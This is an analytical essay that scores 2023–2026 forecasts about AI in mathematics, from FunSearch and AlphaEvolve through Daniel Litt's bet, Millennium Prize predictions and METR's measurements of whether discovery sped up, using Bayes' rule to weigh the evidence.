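Most people who commented on FunSearch in December 2023 gave neither dates nor probabilities, so their forecasts are hard to score. In their announcement, Fawzi and Romera Paredes predicted that the approach would lead to more discoveries in combinatorics and would improve as language models did. They also expected that generating algorithms with language models would become "common practice" in science and industry.

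Forecasters were right that more discoveries would follow, since Quanta Magazine credits AlphaEvolve with improving 23 known results. They were partly right that the method would improve. By December 2024, FunSearch with a newer, general-purpose model was beating top competitors in programming contests that reward the best approximate answer, though people still wrote the basic structure of the code. But newer models barely improved FunSearch's results on cap sets.

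"Common practice" is too vague to score, but there are practical examples. *How much has discovery accelerated?*, a 2026 survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, quotes DeepMind's claim that AlphaEvolve made an important calculation in its Gemini models 23% faster. This cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

When FunSearch was announced, Marcus replied that it was unlikely to be a major factor in curing cancer or making lightweight batteries, and that its solution was probably not very general. Davis made the more testable judgement that some other ways of applying AI to mathematics were more promising than FunSearch. These included learned strategies for building proofs, deep reinforcement learning, and using language models to translate mathematics into formal logic. About six months later, DeepMind announced AlphaProof, which combined all three.

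Davis's ranking was therefore a good forecast. But he went too far in writing that there was "essentially zero reason" to expect FunSearch or any related technique to help with society's pressing scientific and engineering problems. A 1% saving in training time is a modest but real engineering gain.

### Two claims that people often confused

"This technique will not lead to deep mathematics" is a claim about FunSearch and systems like it. "Deep mathematics by AI is far off" is a claim about every technique, including ones that nobody has invented yet, so it needs much more evidence. The critics did not all make both claims:

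| | Will this kind of search lead to deep mathematics? | Is deep mathematics by AI far off? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Davis, January 2024 | Probably not | No forecast |
| Marcus, December 2023 and September 2024 | Probably not | Yes, at least for the Riemann hypothesis |
| Daniel Litt, January 2026 | It could be very useful, but would not automate mathematics | Probably, but with a substantial chance of high-quality research by 2030 |
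| Evidence by December 2026 | Rarely, and with people's help | No |

Davis criticised FunSearch's design but did not say when a more capable AI might arrive. Marcus went further in September 2024 when, according to Häggström, he accused an OpenAI employee of "misleading" the public by suggesting that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis.

Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, was more hopeful than Davis about search but doubted that AI would soon do high-quality research by itself. In a January 2026 interview with Epoch AI, he called AlphaEvolve a "baby version" of an automated search for interesting examples. He thought such a search could have a significant effect on mathematics.

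The claim about the technique has mostly held. AlphaEvolve's successors and imitators still mainly improve examples and bounds, and mathematicians had to recognise AlphaEvolve's deepest discovery, the hypercubes. The claim about AI failed within three years because other methods produced the proofs.

### How much should FunSearch have changed anyone's mind?

Bayes' rule is a way to calculate how much a result should change a forecast. The calculation depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

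Suppose that before FunSearch, someone thought there was a 20% chance that human-level research by AI was near, and that a success like FunSearch's had a 50% chance of happening if such research was near and a 40% chance if it was far off. Out of 100 cases, research would be near in 20, and FunSearch would succeed in 10 of those. Research would be far off in the other 80, and FunSearch would succeed in 32 of those. Research is near in 10 of the 42 cases where FunSearch succeeds, so its success raises the probability that research is near only from 20% to about 24%.

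These numbers are invented, but there are two good reasons to put the probabilities close together. A search with a good evaluator and skeleton can make progress without much mathematical ability, as the FunSearch team's experiment with random edits showed. Selective reporting also brings the ratio closer to 1, because a laboratory that tries many problems and reports the best results will probably have something to announce whether or not human-level research is near. Davis asked which other problems the FunSearch team had tried and noted that the paper did not list them.

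This calculation supports the sceptics' view that FunSearch showed little, but it gives them no reason to become more pessimistic. Someone who started at 20% should have ended slightly above 20%.

The impressive results at the 2025 Olympiad were also weak evidence of how quickly AI was improving. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the US team. Chen rated the five problems that the models solved at 25 or below, and the one they failed at 50. Google's Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 that May, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. The models were therefore likely to solve the five easier problems and fail the hard one whether progress was fast or slow. Epoch AI did see progress in reliability, since the models had only one attempt at each problem and left no logical gaps in the five proofs.

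Epoch AI's judgement about the contest still looks right, but it was not a forecast of slow progress. A year later OpenAI released Astra's ten results.

Some later evidence had a much larger likelihood ratio. FunSearch needed new code for each problem, while OpenAI's October 2026 model solved hundreds of problems in many fields, nearly always from a single prompt. A system with one narrow trick might solve one open problem, but it would be very unlikely to solve hundreds in so many fields.

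*For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (Johnson, 2026) reports seven passes from First Proof's second round. These are stronger evidence than FunSearch's record because the questions were unpublished, so a model could not look up the answers.

Proofs of universal statements are strong evidence because a system that can only search for examples cannot produce them. Suppose a proof such as that of L = BPL had a probability of 0.4 if human-level research was near and 0.05 if it was far off. The likelihood ratio would be 8, and the 24% from the earlier example would rise to about 71%. Multiplying by 8 again for every proof in the same release would be wrong because one model's successes are not independent.

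A single example can also be strong evidence if it was hard enough to find. In July 2026 Alpöge and Claude disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when one set of polynomials can undo another. Their counterexample is a list of polynomials that a mathematician can check by hand. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* reports that Timothy Gowers called the result amazing but noted that a counterexample is not a grand theory. Before then, AI had not solved any problem from another field that was famous enough for Gowers to know about. The cap set record was also a single example, but far fewer people had tried to find a 512-vector cap set than to settle the Jacobian conjecture.

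### Litt's bet and his Millennium forecasts

In March 2025 Litt made a public bet with Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize. Under the terms in Besiroglu's *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper* (2025), Besiroglu wins if, by March 2030, AI can write number theory papers as good as those published in 2025 in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top journal. The AI can use up to $100,000 of computation per paper and can't have detailed mathematical guidance. Litt is the judge. According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, Besiroglu staked $250 and Litt staked $750, so Litt would break even on average if his chance of losing was 25%.

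Besiroglu's page was also a market on Manifold, a site where people trade on forecasts. The market's estimate was 56% in December 2025. A month later, Litt still thought 25% was about right, or a little low. In February 2026, after the first round of First Proof, he wrote "I now expect to lose this bet", as Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) reports. By April the market had risen only to 63%. Litt conceded in August, soon after OpenAI released its ten results.

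He conceded before the *Annals* had accepted an AI-generated paper, saying that the terms had not yet been met but soon would be. His concession is therefore evidence of how much an informed sceptic had changed his mind, not proof that AI had passed the test.

In January 2026 Litt also predicted that AI would solve no Millennium Prize problem autonomously in the next ten years, and that people and AI together would solve at most one. Within eleven months, two had solutions, the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result on the same day as the Riemann proof. Litt's forecast of at most one solution was wrong. His forecast about autonomy is harder to score, because Alpöge guided the Riemann proof and people dispute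 the credit for the first Navier–Stokes solution.

Litt was much better at predicting where a proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come from. He thought it should resemble Weil's proof for curves over finite fields, and the November proof descends from Stepanov's later proof of the same result. But he also presumed a proof would need objects and theories that did not yet exist, which was apparently wrong.

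He had also named some things that would impress him: an interesting new definition, a good new question or conjecture, a theory, or a technique with no clear precursor. Naming them in advance makes it harder to raise the standard after a success. The construction in the Unique Games proof probably qualifies as a new technique, but there is no comparable example of the others.

### When would someone prove the Riemann hypothesis?

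In the year the Riemann hypothesis was proved, several people gave dates or probabilities for a proof. Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, also had a long-running question about the hypothesis. The Metaculus estimates below are the ones Häggström and Mowshowitz reported.

| Date in 2026 | Forecaster | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January | Litt | 15% chance of a proof within ten years |
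| July | Metaculus | A solution in the 2040s |
| About October | Terence Tao | 2050 |
| November, days before the announcement | Metaculus | About 2035 |

A 15% chance over ten years is about 1.6% a year if the chance is constant. The proof was therefore a surprise even by Litt's estimate, though the estimate may still have been reasonable.

The Metaculus estimate moved in the right direction but too slowly. Mowshowitz points out that many forecasters do not update their forecasts regularly, so forecasters' actual expectation in November was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, but still much later than 2026.

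AI did no better at this forecast. Mowshowitz shows an exchange in which Claude gave a 0.05% chance of a proof within a 40-day window and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". If the chance were constant over time, the Metaculus date of 2035 would imply about 0.9% for the same window. Claude later said its biggest mistake was not considering that someone might be asking because the proof already existed.

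After the announcement, the price of a contract on P versus NP being resolved before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% in about a week. Mowshowitz thought 5% had been too low but called the rise an overreaction. Traders also put the chance of a verified solution in the remaining 37 days of 2026 at 16%, which he considered too high.

### Forecasts of fast progress

Jacob Hilton, an AI safety researcher, made one of the better forecasts in *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* (2025). He thought it plausible that AI would be vastly superhuman at mathematics in the late 2020s or early 2030s, meaning that it could prove or disprove within a few hours any statement that a human mathematician could have settled in about ten years.

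Hilton's main reason was that computers can check answers and formal proofs. Automatic feedback is also easy to get in board games and video games, and researchers had needed relatively little effort to build superhuman AI for them. He thought two additions might be enough for mathematics: a way to generate suitable problems automatically, and a reliable way to translate ordinary mathematics into formal statements. He based the forecast on how training works rather than on any one system such as FunSearch.

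About a year later, Hilton wrote that he had if anything underestimated the pace of progress, and that superhuman theorem proving was likely before the end of the decade. His original standard is very demanding, and there is no evidence that AI had met it by December 2026. OpenAI's October model fully solved only about 6% of the problems it tried, though nobody knows how many of the rest a person could solve in ten years.

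A reader of Hilton's 2025 post quoted a bolder scenario that the blogger L Rudolf L had published that February. In it, Google DeepMind uses a huge amount of computation to solve a Millennium Prize problem almost entirely with AI in 2025 or 2026. The scenario was right about the timing but not the company. This is only modest evidence of forecasting skill, since many people write scenarios and readers are more likely to remember the ones that come true.

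Others expected far too much. In August 2026 the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki predicted that by the end of the year AI would solve about 99% of the questions open at the time. METR calls this an extreme view, and in early December the prediction was nowhere near coming true.

It is too early to judge Tsimerman's prediction that AI will be superhuman at mathematics within a few years. It is also too early to tell whether AI and mathematicians will jointly win a Fields Medal by 2030, as Thang Luong, who leads a reasoning team at Google DeepMind, hopes they will (Castelvecchi, 2026).

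### Has mathematical discovery become faster?

In August 2026, METR tried to measure this using lists of problems that people had written before AI could solve them. Such lists prevent an AI lab from choosing only the problems its model can solve.

| List | Problems | Solved by August 2026 | Solved with AI in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hilbert's problems (1900) | 28, counting parts separately | 12 | 0 |
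| Millennium Prize Problems (2000) | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Smale's problems (1998) | 18 | 5 | 1 |
| The Open Problems Project, on computational geometry | 78 | 17 | 0 |
| Ben Green's open problems (from 2018) | 101 | 13 by the end of 2025, then 2 and half of another | 1 and half of another |

METR concluded that discovery had probably sped up, but called the evidence from these lists weak. Green's list shows why. Mathematicians had solved just under two of its problems a year since 2019. At that rate, the chance of at least three solutions in the first seven or eight months of 2026, counting the half-solved problem as one, would have been a little more than one in ten.

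The Erdős problems are more numerous, but their dates are less reliable. METR took the year of each solution from the paper cited on Bloom's website, although Bloom warns against using the site in this way. METR also could not explain why the number of solutions rose in 2024. It used AI agents to collect and analyse the data, and warned that mistakes probably remained. Submissions of combinatorics papers to a preprint server roughly doubled between January and July 2026, but more papers do not necessarily mean more discoveries.

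These figures were out of date within months. In 2026, AI contributed to solving the Navier–Stokes problem, the Riemann hypothesis and the Jacobian conjecture, which are three of the 18 problems on Smale's list. People had solved four in the previous 27 years. At that rate, the chance of three or more solutions in a single year would be about one in 2,000. This is strong evidence of faster progress on famous problems, but it doesn't show that mathematics as a whole sped up by the same amount, because laboratories have a reason to concentrate on famous problems.

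METR also looked at seven records of improvements to algorithms, including those for compression, chess and matrix multiplication, and found no clear acceleration. This was surprising, because programs can score many of these improvements automatically, which should suit systems like AlphaEvolve. The result supports the sceptics' claim about the technique, though laboratories may be keeping some discoveries secret.

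METR's figures predate OpenAI's October proof about matrix multiplication, which lowered the bound on the exponent about 50 times as much as the six improvements between 2010 and 2024 combined.

### Why the forecasts were wrong

Forecasts that underestimated AI's progress often assumed that AI would need the same abilities as a human mathematician. Litt told Be Giant that the abilities he thought were missing proved easier to add than he had expected, and that some were unnecessary because the models' superhuman strengths could make up for their absence. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Castelvecchi that as recently as 2025, people had thought language models might never go beyond their training data. Judging AI by FunSearch alone would also have led people to underestimate its progress, because the methods that later produced proofs were not yet public.

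Forecasts that expected progress too soon gave too much weight to AI's successes and too little to its failures. When Naskręcki predicted that AI would solve nearly everything by the end of the year, it had solved only a few famous problems and failed on most of the Erdős problems. The traders who bet on P versus NP had just seen AI solve one extremely hard problem, but the finite-field proofs offered a promising model for solving that problem, and P versus NP has nothing comparable.

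Treating mathematical ability as a single scale can make forecasts of AI progress too slow or too fast. Litt said he had imagined that an AI able to write one *Annals*-level paper could write any of them, which probably made the first such paper seem further away than it was. After the Riemann proof, the same assumption would make P versus NP seem closer than the evidence justifies.
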